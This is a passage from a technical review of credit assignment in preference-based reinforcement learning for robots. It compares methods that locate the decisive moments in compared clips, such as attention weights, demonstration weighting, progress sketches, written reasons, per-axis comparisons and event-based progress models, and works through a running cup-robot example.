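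Attention weights are never negative, so every target in a clip has the same sign as the clip's total, which is a poor fit for mixed-quality segments. Suppose that in clip A the world model gives 80% of its attention to the drop, because it determines where the cup ends up, and 20% to the clean reach. The true total is −1, so the targets are −0.8 for the drop and −0.2 for the reach. The true rewards of −3 and +2 would receive a penalty of 4.84, while rewards equal to the targets would receive none. Clip B has a true total of zero, so the targets for the collision and the placing are both zero, however the world model divides its attention.

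The cross-entropy loss can still make the rewards differ from one another, since the targets are only a soft constraint. But clip A requires opposite signs for a clean reach and a drop, and the penalty discourages this.

The moments that best predict the future may also not be the ones people care about. If the bottle rolls off the table and out of view, it has little effect on later states, even if the person watching minded that most. A change in the arm's direction helps predict much of what follows, but it may not matter to anyone.

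The method nevertheless improved on *PEBBLE*, the system it extends. With scripted answers, its average normalised success rate on six robot-arm tasks was 66%, compared with 56% for *PEBBLE*. On three walking tasks, it achieved 59% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 48% for *PEBBLE*. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the answers wrong than *PEBBLE* did with none wrong.

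Verma and Metcalf also tried dividing the predicted total evenly among the steps. This did about as well as *PEBBLE*, and sometimes better, but not as well as dividing it according to the attention weights. So the attention weights helped, at least on these tasks. When the penalty was strong enough to outweigh the choices, the agent learned nothing, as expected, since the world model has no information about whether an event is good or bad.

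In an earlier version of the method, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) address a problem that the 2024 version leaves aside. A person may prefer a clip only because something bad happened in the other one, they point out. If someone chose clip B because the cup was dropped in clip A, nothing in clip B deserves extra credit. They therefore trained an additional network to predict the choice from both clips together, and measured how strongly its prediction depended on each step.

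This at least treats the decisive moment as a property of the pair. But the extra network learns from the same choices as the reward model, so it can also fit a coincidence instead of a cause. The method also forces every importance value in the rejected clip to be negative, so the clean reach in clip A would still get some of the blame. In the main test, an eight-by-eight grid with a scripted teacher, the full method needed 40 comparisons to learn a suitable reward and reach the goal, while *PEBBLE* needed 96.

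### Weights from a demonstration

A demonstration shows what good steps look like, which neither the choices nor the environment can show directly. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses this in a method called Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW). For every step in a compared clip, SPW finds the most similar state and action in an expert demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The step's weight is

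$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. A very high temperature gives every step the same weight. SPW fixes the weights before it trains the reward model, then puts the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat{r}_t$ into the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose a demonstration shows the cup robot making a clean reach and a correct placing, so that these events have a distance of 0, and the two flaws have a distance of 2. With $\tau = 0.7$, the best setting in the paper's tests, one choice of B over A changes the rewards as follows, starting from zero with a learning rate of 1:

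| Clip | Event | Weight | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | Clean reach | 0.95 | −0.47 |
| A (rejected) | Drop | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| B (preferred) | Knocked bottle | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| B (preferred) | Correct placing | 0.95 | +0.47 |

SPW weights moments by their resemblance to expert behaviour, so flawed moments get little weight. This works as intended in the preferred clip, where nearly all the credit goes to the placing and hardly any to the collision. It does harm in the rejected clip, where the clean reach gets almost all the blame and the drop almost none.

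More comparisons would help, but slowly. People strongly prefer the flawless clip C to both A and B, and the difference lies entirely in the flaws. Because each flaw has a weight of only 0.05, the model can reproduce these preferences only if the combined gap between the rewards for the two good events and those for the two flaws is about nine times as large as it would be with equal weights. Flaws get more weight in a clip that contains nothing better, such as clip D, where the arm knocks over the bottle and then drops the cup. In this example, SPW therefore learns about flaws mainly from clips that are bad throughout rather than from mixed ones.

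On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, SPW's success rates averaged 69% with one demonstration and 200 scripted comparisons. The standard reward model averaged 42%, Preference Transformer 50%, and LiRE, which learns from ranked lists, 56%. Those three methods had no demonstration, but copying the demonstration alone also worked less well than SPW on a box-closing task. The copying policy succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 47% for SPW with 100 comparisons.

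The paper also tried SPW's weights in the penalty from Hindsight PRIOR. With 200 comparisons, the success rate fell from 75% to 37% for sweeping an object and from 59% to 33% for pulling a handle. The paper suggests the penalty conflicts with the loss on the choices. Giving every target in a clip the same sign would produce such a conflict whenever the clip contains both good and bad steps.

Experienced human annotators compared 200 pairs on each of two tasks. Policies trained with SPW closed the box 56% of the time and swept an object into a hole 70% of the time, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. These results are encouraging, though SPW again used the extra demonstration.

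The method depends on the demonstration covering the situations in the clips. If the expert worked at a table with no bottle, steering around the bottle would look unlike anything in the demonstration, so SPW would give that step little weight, even though it may be what a person liked about the clip. A good but unusual grip would have the same problem. In the experiments, the demonstrations came from a policy trained with SAC, and the clips came from the training records of such algorithms, so the demonstrations may have matched the clips more closely than human ones would.

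### Learning a policy without trusting single steps

PAWS, the method by Taranovic and colleagues, instead avoids using the step values one at a time because they are unreliable. It builds on the regret formula from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, so its network learns each step's advantage, which is the step's regret with the sign reversed.

Reward networks are usually trained on whole segments but then used to value single steps. Taranovic and colleagues describe this mismatch as a shift between the network's training data and the data it is used on. That description is a little misleading for the simpler of their two networks, which evaluates one step at a time in both cases. The more basic problem is that errors in the step values can cancel when summed over a segment, but not when the policy relies on a single step.

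PAWS keeps the sum. If $A(\sigma)$ is the total advantage of a segment, the new policy maximises

$$\sum_{\sigma} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(\sigma)}{\lambda}\right) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The policy imitates every recorded action but gives more weight to actions from better segments. The value of $\lambda$ controls how strongly it favors them. PAWS sets $\lambda$ automatically so that a chosen share of the segments, 10% in the robot-arm tests, contributes meaningfully to the update.

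Earlier results showed that this beats single-step values on ten robot-arm tasks. In a further test, the network was trained once on 64-step segments, and the policy was then updated with shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78% with 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. This supports the claim that errors cancel less well over short pieces, although the consistent quality of the recorded segments also helped.

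Ten people who hadn't worked on the method also gave 50 answers on each of two tasks. PAWS opened a door 86% or 82% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer and 74% for plain imitation of the recorded data. On the other task, pressing a button, PAWS beat Preference Transformer by only one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

For the cup robot, the outcome depends on which clips are in the data. Clip C has a regret of 0, clip B has 4, and clip A has 5 if the cup breaks. With $\lambda = 1$, PAWS gives the actions in clip C about 55 times the weight of those in clip B, so the robot hardly learns to imitate knocking the bottle. This works without identifying which part of clip B was bad, because the data includes a flawless clip to copy.

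If the data contain only clips A and B in equal numbers, B has 2.7 times the weight of A, so the policy learns to knock over the bottle in the starting scene 73% of the time. The best plan would combine the clean reach from A with the placing from B, but PAWS can't pick out these parts because it gives every action in a segment the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues suggest adding a learned weight for each step, which would again raise the question of how to determine those weights.

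Hejna and colleagues go further and dispense with both the reward model and the separate advantage network. Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), uses a standard result for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied. For such an agent, the best policy $\pi^*$ and the advantage $A^*$ determine each other:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus. If people choose by regret, the probability of choosing a segment depends on its summed advantages. CPL replaces each advantage with the logarithm of the policy's own action probability, which gives

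$$P[\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\Big(-\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) - \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)\Big]\Big)}.$$

Here $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment, $\sigma^-$ is the rejected one and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. CPL trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with the same kind of loss that a reward model would use. The policy's action probabilities must sum to one in every state, which also removes the arbitrary constant that equal-length comparisons leave undetermined.

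This makes training simpler. In tests with camera images, CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10 hours, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for a method with a separate reward model. CPL did better than earlier methods on five of six robot-arm tasks when the policy received the state directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison. The scripted answers followed the same regret formula that CPL assumes.

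CPL still has the credit assignment problem, even without a reward model, because its formula treats every step in a segment equally apart from the discount. Suppose the only options in the starting scene are a clean reach and knocking over the bottle, and the policy initially gives each a probability of 50%. With $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the learning rate all equal to 1, one choice of B over A raises the probability of knocking over the bottle to 73%. A later choice of C over B lowers it to 39%. A standard reward model makes the same initial mistake and needs the same kind of comparison to correct it.

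Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy when given unlimited answers that follow the regret formula. They also show why a finite number can leave many policies tied. There are usually far more state-action combinations than comparisons, so the policy can change without changing any difference between summed log-probabilities. To break ties, they give the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions, including the flawed ones in a mixed-quality segment.

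CPL seems to need many comparisons. In tests by Taranovic and colleagues with 50 answers per task, its average success rate was 43%, below the 46% from simply imitating the recorded data. When Hejna and colleagues used the human answers from Kim's team, they first trained a separate network to judge whole segments and used it to label many more pairs. CPL then scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where Preference Transformer scored 87, but 48 on a walking dataset, where Preference Transformer scored 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the rule-based answers for the walking dataset didn't follow the regret formula.

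### Checking the weights against people's reasons

None of these papers compares the inferred weights with what people said had decided their choices. Kim and colleagues inspect plots of the weights, as does *PrefMMT*. SPW's learned rewards resemble the true reward much more closely than a standard model's do, but that doesn't show which moments its annotators were reacting to. Taranovic and colleagues compare their policies with an expert policy. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and leave the comparison with human attention to future work.

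Better task performance doesn't show that the weights pick out the moments that decided a choice, either. In both the spacecraft task and the 2017 robot experiments, some agents did better with a learned reward than with the true one. A set of weights could therefore make the agent learn faster while emphasizing the wrong moments.

One could test this directly by asking people, right after each choice, which event decided it, and then checking whether the largest weights fall on that event. Pairs with offsetting flaws would be the most informative, since a viewer can give several plausible reasons for choosing either clip. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects the kind of data this test needs, because people record reasons along with their choices. Its reward model trains on those reasons directly, so when people are willing to give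 them, there is less need to infer the decisive moment.

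## Asking people for more than one choice per pair

Someone who has just chosen clip B can often say why, but most systems record only the choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also uses people's reasons, but its reward model predicts them from a summary of the whole preferred clip, so the reasons don't show which step mattered.

Other methods ask people to point to good and bad moments, or to judge the clips separately on qualities such as speed and care. This takes longer per pair, so a fair test would compare these methods with collecting more choices in the same amount of time, but few studies do this.

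### Drawing progress as a curve

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw a curve under the video of an episode. The curve shows how close the robot seems to be to finishing the task, from 0 to 1, and a band at the top marks success. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

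Annotators largely agreed on which frames in an episode were better, but they often used different scales. The network therefore learns mainly from the order of frames within an episode. If a sketch places frame $x_q$ more than 0.2 above frame $x_t$, the loss for that pair is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; \hat{r}(x_t) - \hat{r}(x_q) + 0.1\},$$

which falls to zero once the predicted reward for $x_q$ is at least 0.1 higher. Another term sets the scale, by pushing the rewards of successful frames above 0.9 and those of unsuccessful frames below 0.7.

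For a block-stacking task, annotators sketched 1,201 episodes of up to 200 frames each, which takes about eight hours at 500 frames a minute. The reward model then labelled a much larger store of recordings, and the policy trained on those without further practice. On a real arm, the policy stacked ordinary blocks in 60% of attempts and unfamiliar ones in 40%. Early policies often behaved in ways that the reward model overrated, so annotators also sketched some of those policies' episodes, usually over two or three rounds.

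Cabi and colleagues did not compare sketches with choices between clips, so their results don't show which makes better use of people's time. They also warn that sketching is not well suited for tasks where speed matters or for repetitive movements such as walking.

For the cup robot, a sketch of progress in clip A would rise during the clean reach and fall at the drop, which would solve most of the credit assignment problem. In clip B, the curve might not dip when the arm hits the bottle, because knocking over the bottle doesn't move the cup further from the shelf. Progress labels can miss side effects like this, whether people draw them or software generates them, as in "Long tasks for robots and language-model agents".

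### Marking progress and setbacks

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) asked raters for less detail. Their agent follows spoken-style instructions in a simulated house, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters watched five-minute episodes and clicked wherever the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake.

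They didn't ask raters to compare episodes because two open-ended conversations in different rooms have too little in common. Even episodes that start identically soon diverge. Instead, their inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model compares two moments of the same episode. The network gives a utility $U_t$ to everything that has happened up to time $t$. For an earlier moment $t$ and a later moment $t'$, the loss is

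$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(U_{t'} - U_t) & \text{if the marks between them show progress,} \\ -\log \sigma(U_t - U_{t'}) & \text{if they show setbacks,} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The reward for a step is the change in utility, $U_{t+1} - U_t$.

The cup clips show what this adds. Suppose a rater marks all four events. The table compares one update from these marks with the earlier update from a choice of B over A, using the same starting rewards of zero and learning rate of 1:

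| Event | True reward | One choice | Four marks | Choice and marks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reach | +2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Drop | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Knocked bottle | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Correct placing | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Training on the four answers from the marks gets every sign right, while training on the single yes-or-no answer from the choice gets two of the four wrong. But after training on the marks alone, the rewards in each clip add up to zero, and more training on the same marks would keep all four rewards the same size. The marks don't indicate that a drop is worse than a fallen bottle, because nobody has compared the two. The choice does, so collecting both could be useful.

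Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every mark as equally important. They also worry that a short-sighted agent might avoid a step that raters often mark as a setback, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

After training on these rewards as well as on human examples, the agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people, or 93% of the human success rate. It did significantly better than an agent trained by imitation alone. However, this required raters to make 5.1 million marks, about 14 per episode, on recordings that would take about 30,000 hours to watch at normal speed. There was again no comparison with a reward model trained on choices.

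### Scores given while the agent learns

People can instead score the agent continuously while it learns. The best evidence against taking these scores at face value comes from *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which reanalysed scores from 50 people. They had watched agents learn three games, for five or ten minutes per game, and rated the agents on a continuous scale from −1 to 1.

Very similar pieces of behaviour often received quite different scores at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that raters' standards rise during training. Someone who rewards an agent early on just for exploring may later expect it to head for the goal. This is plausible, but each piece was only three frames long, so two pieces can look the same even when the agent is searching a new area in one and going back over an old one in the other. A consistent rater could reasonably score them differently.

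*Pref-GUIDE* turns the scores into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and compares every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, it records a tie. A reward model then learns from these comparisons in the usual way.

In all three games, this trained better agents than fitting the scores directly when the feedback came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than direct fitting in one game. A version in which the 50 people's reward models voted on each comparison performed best overall, and in two games it beat rewards that experts had written by hand.

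These results are evidence against using absolute scores, but not against asking people about individual moments. Sketching and the inter-temporal loss also rely mostly on order within an episode, for much the same reason. A drawback of the short windows is that if the cup robot knocks over the bottle six seconds before it places the cup, *Pref-GUIDE* never compares the two events directly.

### From written reasons to highlights

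*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people explain their choices in ordinary language. After choosing a clip, a person can write something like "it kept away from people and moved slowly". The language model GPT-4 matches the text to a list of features and identifies whether the person liked or disliked each one and whether its value was high or low. A program then measures each of these features at every step of the preferred clip and highlights the stretch where it is highest or lowest.

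Training adds two terms to the usual loss on choices:

$$L = L_{\text{choices}} - \alpha_+ \sum_{t \in h^+} \lambda^{\,e-t}\, \hat{r}_t + \alpha_- \sum_{t \in h^-} \lambda^{\,e-t}\, \hat{r}_t.$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the liked and disliked stretches, $e$ is the last step of a stretch, and $\lambda$ gives earlier steps less weight. The two signs are the reverse of those printed in the paper, to match its stated aim of raising rewards in liked stretches and lowering them in disliked ones. These terms are linear in the rewards, so their gradient does not shrink as the rewards grow. The weights $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ therefore have to be small enough that the choices still affect the learned rewards.

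This suits mixed-quality clips because the preferred clip can contain a disliked stretch. Someone could choose clip B and add that the arm hit the bottle, and training would lower the reward for that stretch. But the program searches only the preferred clip, so if the person writes that the arm dropped the cup in clip A, the program has no drop to highlight in clip B. The designer must also write a measure for each feature in advance.

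In simulation, a running robot learned faster from 200 choices with highlights than from 400 choices alone. But the scripted teacher chose which moments to highlight by forward speed, which is most of what that task rewards, so the highlights nearly revealed the reward. Highlights alone, with 400 queries, led to a final return of 968, compared with 2,378 for 200 queries with both highlights and choices.

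The human test used a simulated robot that had to pass between people to reach a goal. Two groups of 20 people each answered 20 questions, and only one group could add explanations. The robot reached a reward of about 0.8 with that group's answers and 0.6 with the other group's. The experiment took about 25 minutes per person, but Holk and colleagues don't report the groups' times separately, so it is unclear how much time writing explanations added. People explained 61% of their choices. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader in 86% of cases about which features an explanation mentioned, but the person hadn't mentioned about 12% of the features GPT-4 reported.

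### Turning a correction into many comparisons

People can also step in and show the robot what it should have done. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each correction pairs the path the person chose with the path the robot had planned.

The obvious approach is to record one preference for the corrected path as a whole. The alternative is to divide both paths into 30 matching points and record a preference at each. For each preference, the loss is

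$$L = -\log \Theta\!\left(\frac{V(x^{\text{corrected}}) - V(x^{\text{planned}})}{\sigma_p}\right),$$

where $V$ is the learned value, $\Theta$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has almost the same shape as the logistic curve, and $\sigma_p$ sets how noisy the preferences are.

Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could identify where the person wanted the object to go. They measured error as divergence from the correct answer, with zero as a perfect score. The error was 0.70 with one preference per correction and 0.07 with 30. With a linear value function, the two errors were much closer, at 1.70 and 1.57.

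A program labels the 30 preferences, so they are not 30 human judgements. If someone steers the arm around the bottle and then follows the robot's original plan to the shelf, the program labels every later point on the corrected path as better, even where the two paths are the same. Training also used the correct goals directly, so the values didn't come from the preferences alone. Nobody has yet used these values to train a policy.

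The timing of a correction also carries information. One version of the program treats the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse until the person intervenes, so it ranks each step above the next. This seems wrong for a mixed-quality clip such as clip A, which begins with a clean reach. Another version allows the value to rise to a peak before it falls, but it was less accurate at identifying the goal and predicting when people would intervene. The need to estimate where the peak was may have outweighed the benefit of a more realistic assumption.

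### Asking which feature mattered

People can say in what respect one clip was better, instead of pointing to a moment. Some participants in the route study by Wilde and colleagues wanted to do this but couldn't.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each choice with a question about which feature was most responsible for it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the probability that a person names feature $f$ is

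$$P(f) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w_f\, |\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\, w_i\, |\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)|\big)},$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's weight, $\Phi_f$ is its total over a clip, and $\beta$ sets how reliably people name the most important feature. The system multiplies this by the probability of the choice and updates its estimate of the weights.

The formula works only if designers define features so that more is better. People would hardly ever name "dropped cups", with a weight of −3, but they could name "cup not dropped", with a weight of +3. If the other three events in the cup example have weights of 2 and $\beta = 1$, a person names "cup not dropped" about 48% of the time and each of the others about 17% of the time. The choice gives one bit of information, and naming one of four features can give up to two more. Naming a feature also helps show how much each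 event matters, which the marks left open.

In simulated driving with seven features, asking the extra question produced more accurate rewards from the same number of comparisons, even when the answers were noisy. In a user study (with ten participants, according to Wilde and colleagues), people preferred the resulting driving style and said training the car was a better experience. People could also answer the extra question with "I don't know", and the system then used only their choice.

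In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which clip or object was better overall and which was better on each feature, then weighted the two kinds of answer equally in the loss. They also asked people to describe what mattered, and assumed that any feature left out was irrelevant to that choice. They created extra training pairs by swapping the irrelevant features between the two options and keeping the person's answer.

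In the cup example, suppose someone picks B and mentions everything except the bottle. The original pair raises the reward for knocking the bottle over, and the swapped pair lowers it by the same amount. The reward stays at zero instead of rising to +0.5, which is an improvement, but the model still doesn't learn to avoid the bottle, even though the person may have disliked the collision and not thought it decisive.

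Peng and colleagues measured the effort involved by having 36 people choose between mushrooms with six features. Those who also compared every feature took significantly longer than those who only chose, and found it harder to describe their preferences. The third group, which compared every feature and also described the important ones, showed neither difference. This is odd because that group had the most to do, but with 12 people per group, the result could be due to chance.

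### Comparing clips on each axis

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) drop the overall choice. Annotators watch two full attempts side by side and compare them on several axes, such as speed, hygiene or quality of placement. On some tasks they name the axes themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a robot plates a slice of toast in two videos. In one it uses its gripper fingers instead of the spatula, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. It is hard to say which attempt is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic.

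The reward model takes the name of an axis $l$ as an extra input, and the loss adds up a Bradley–Terry term for each axis:

$$L = -\sum_{l} \log \sigma\big(\hat{R}(\tau^+_l \mid l) - \hat{R}(\tau^-_l \mid l)\big),$$

where $\tau^+_l$ is the attempt the annotator preferred on axis $l$ and $\tau^-_l$ is the other one. The model drops any axis on which the annotator called the attempts equal.

For the cup clips, an annotator might prefer B on "gets the cup onto the shelf" and A on "leaves the bottle standing". That gives two clear answers instead of one difficult one, but each answer still covers the whole clip. If each event has a separate reward on each axis, the shelf answer correctly raises the reward for placing the cup and lowers the reward for dropping it, but it also raises the reward for knocking over the bottle and lowers the reward for the clean reach. The bottle answer does the opposite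 for all four events. If the two axes are added together, the changes cancel and each event's total reward stays the same.

Torne and colleagues keep the axes separate. They train the policy to reproduce recorded behaviour given that behaviour's score on each axis, then condition it on high scores on all of them. The cup policy would be trained on A with a good bottle score and B with a good shelf score, and would have to combine the two.

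They tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each. The comparison methods used a single overall preference, with either the same number of pairs or roughly the same number of labels:

| Task | Separate axes | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, similar labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% |
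| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Placing a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% |

The best method without preferences, which imitated the demonstrations and successful attempts, averaged 37%.

Asking about separate axes also took less human time on the toast task. Annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, using 41 different names for the axes. Because one viewing of a pair was enough for about five answers, Torne and colleagues report that each answer was about 1.85 times as fast as an overall choice. At that rate, each pair took about 2.7 times as long as an overall choice, and the whole set took as long as about 800 overall choices. The comparison method with a similar number of labels used 1,492 overall choices, which took nearly twice as long, and its success rate was only 10%.

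This is the strongest evidence that more detailed questions can be worth the extra time, though other things may also have helped. The task of placing the cube in a chosen bowl favours separate axes by design, because each bowl has its own axis. Annotators named their own axes only on the toast task, so most of the evidence concerns axes that researchers had picked. In a simulated task of putting two objects away, the success rate was 84% with separate axes and 73% or 79% with overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error.

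Another simulated task tested whether the policy could combine qualities from different recordings. The recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. The policy trained with separate axes learned to place the nut on the right peg in about 253 time steps, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390.

A plot of a single attempt at the table-setting task suggests that separate axes can also help with credit assignment. The reward for placing each item peaked near the moment the robot put it down, whereas the overall reward spiked near the end, when nothing important was happening. Each axis was about a particular event, such as placing the cup, so an answer about one axis also indicated roughly when to look. An axis such as "smoothness" wouldn't indicate this.

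Asking the robot for high scores on every axis works only if it can achieve them together. If the bottle blocks the only route to the shelf, someone still has to decide how much a fallen bottle matters compared with a placed cup. An overall choice between A and B would settle that, but separate answers about each axis don't.

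## Long tasks for robots and language-model agents

An attempt at a task that takes minutes usually mixes good and bad behavior, while a clip of one or two seconds may be good or bad throughout. If a robot does each step of a 20-step task cleanly 95% of the time, only 36% of its attempts will be free of mistakes, and the flawed ones will still contain more than 18 clean steps on average.

Recordings of real robots show a similar mix of progress and setbacks. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 recordings from several sources for *Event2Reward* and kept 72,592. Of the 25,592 attempts that clearly succeeded, 30% included a stall or a setback from which the robot recovered. Failed attempts often made some progress. The recordings include many tests of imperfect policies, so 30% isn't a general rate for robots, but successful trajectories can still contain poor segments.

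People can mark the good and bad moments by hand, but this took millions of marks in the largest project described earlier. Many current systems therefore get some or all of their information about individual moments from the time elapsed in a demonstration, the outcome of the task or another AI model.

### Progress that follows the clock

Elapsed time is the easiest local label to produce, because nobody has to watch the video. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets a progress score of $t/T$, so the score climbs steadily from near 0 to 1. These labels are reasonable if nothing goes wrong along the way.

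Progress scores based on elapsed time are wrong when the robot has a setback. Nie and colleagues give the example of a robot that drops a cup while moving it from a table to a shelf. If the drop happens four seconds into a ten-second attempt, and the robot then picks the cup up and finishes, the score rises from 0.4 just before the drop to 0.5 a second later, even though the cup is back on the table.

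*Event2Reward* turns progress scores into rewards by adding their change to the ordinary task reward:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \beta\,\big(\gamma\, p_{t+1} - p_t\big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted progress, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma$ close to 1, a reward model that had learned these labels would give the robot about +0.1 over the second in which it dropped the cup. In theory, a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best, as with the entering-and-leaving bonuses Skalse and colleagues described. But it can make learning much slower, and time on a real robot is expensive.

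A common test of progress models doesn't reveal this fault. It measures how closely predicted progress correlates with time in successful videos, so a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score.

### What comparisons add in Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, combine elapsed-time labels with comparisons between whole trajectories. Their model, Robometer, starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and takes an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos as input. The number of frames is fixed so the model can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality.

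The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}.$$

The progress part compares the model's prediction at each frame of the first video with $t/T$, using ten levels of progress instead of a single number. The preference part is the cross-entropy loss for predicting which video carries out the instruction better. The success part trains the model to recognise at each frame whether the robot has finished.

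The training data contain just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Liang and colleagues build pairs from them in three ways:

- They pair a success with a failure at the same task, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one.
- They pair a video of the instructed task with a video of a different task.
- They pair part of a demonstration with an edited version in which some of the video plays backwards.

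Unlabelled failures have no progress scores because nobody knows how far along the robot was at each frame, so they enter training only through the comparisons.

To find out what the comparisons add, Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without them, then tested each version on robots and scenes from three universities that were not in the training data:

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts | Gap in final reward between success and failure |
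|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The middle column runs from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, 0.31 would mean that the final rewards put 66% of pairs in the right order, and 0.64 would mean 82%. The comparisons clearly help the model distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The correlation with time hardly changes, as expected, because a reward can score well on that measure just by tracking elapsed time.

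Robometer compares trajectories with a separate output that takes both videos as input and picks the better one, rather than by adding up scores for each video as the 2017 system does. The comparisons therefore affect Robometer's progress scores only through the layers that the outputs share. Liang and colleagues also tried giving each trajectory its own score and using the Bradley–Terry formula to compare the scores, but agreement with the true ranking fell to 0.33.

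Removing the edited videos reduced agreement the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. Agreement was 0.59 without the pairs that differed in quality and 0.56 without the pairs from different tasks. Frames that play backwards also have falling progress labels, so removing the edited videos removes local information as well as comparisons, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Reversed video is an imperfect substitute for a real mistake. For the cup robot, it would show the arm carrying the cup back to the table rather than the cup slipping and rolling away. Still, in one of the paper's examples, Robometer's progress score drops sharply when a robot lets go of a marker near a pen holder.

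The scores can also train a policy. When a real robot arm practiced taking a bowl out of a dish rack, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, an earlier model that rates progress from 1 to 5, the success rate reached 55%.

### Comparing moments within one attempt

Nie and colleagues use comparisons within a trajectory. After the cup falls, it's hard to say how much progress remains, but it is clearly less than just before the drop. If $a$ is the moment before the drop and the robot never recovers, each later moment $t$ that shows the loss adds

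$$\big(\max\{0,\; p_t - p_a + 0.1\}\big)^2$$

to the loss. With the elapsed-time scores of 0.4 before the drop and 0.5 after it, the penalty is 0.04, and it disappears once the later score is 0.3 or lower. If the robot does recover, the score during the setback should be lower than both before and after it. During a stall, the score should stay within 0.02 of where it was. Elapsed-time labels from clean successes set the overall scale.

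This method still needs people. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the events in each recording, and human annotators marked the same recordings without seeing the model's answers. A third party reviewed the disagreements. In one collection of 8,146 recordings, the model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time. When Nie and colleagues adapted the reward model to a new real-robot task, they needed event marks on only five flawed attempts, and the marking took about a minute.

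Their most relevant experiment tests local relations against whole-trajectory comparisons on the same data. Every version of the reward model started from the same network, which had learned elapsed-time labels from clean successes. One version then also learned from 2,559 further attempts by comparing successes with failures at the same task. Another learned from the order of moments within those same attempts. Each reward model then trained policies on four long simulated tasks:

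| Reward | Average success during training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and whole-trajectory comparisons | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Elapsed time and local relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| Local relations only | 8.3% | 17.9% |

Each row shows the type of data used in the last stage of the reward model's training. The version trained on whole-trajectory comparisons picked the successful attempt in 95% of unseen pairs. This did not improve the policy, because learning to rank whole attempts did not teach the reward model which moments to reward.

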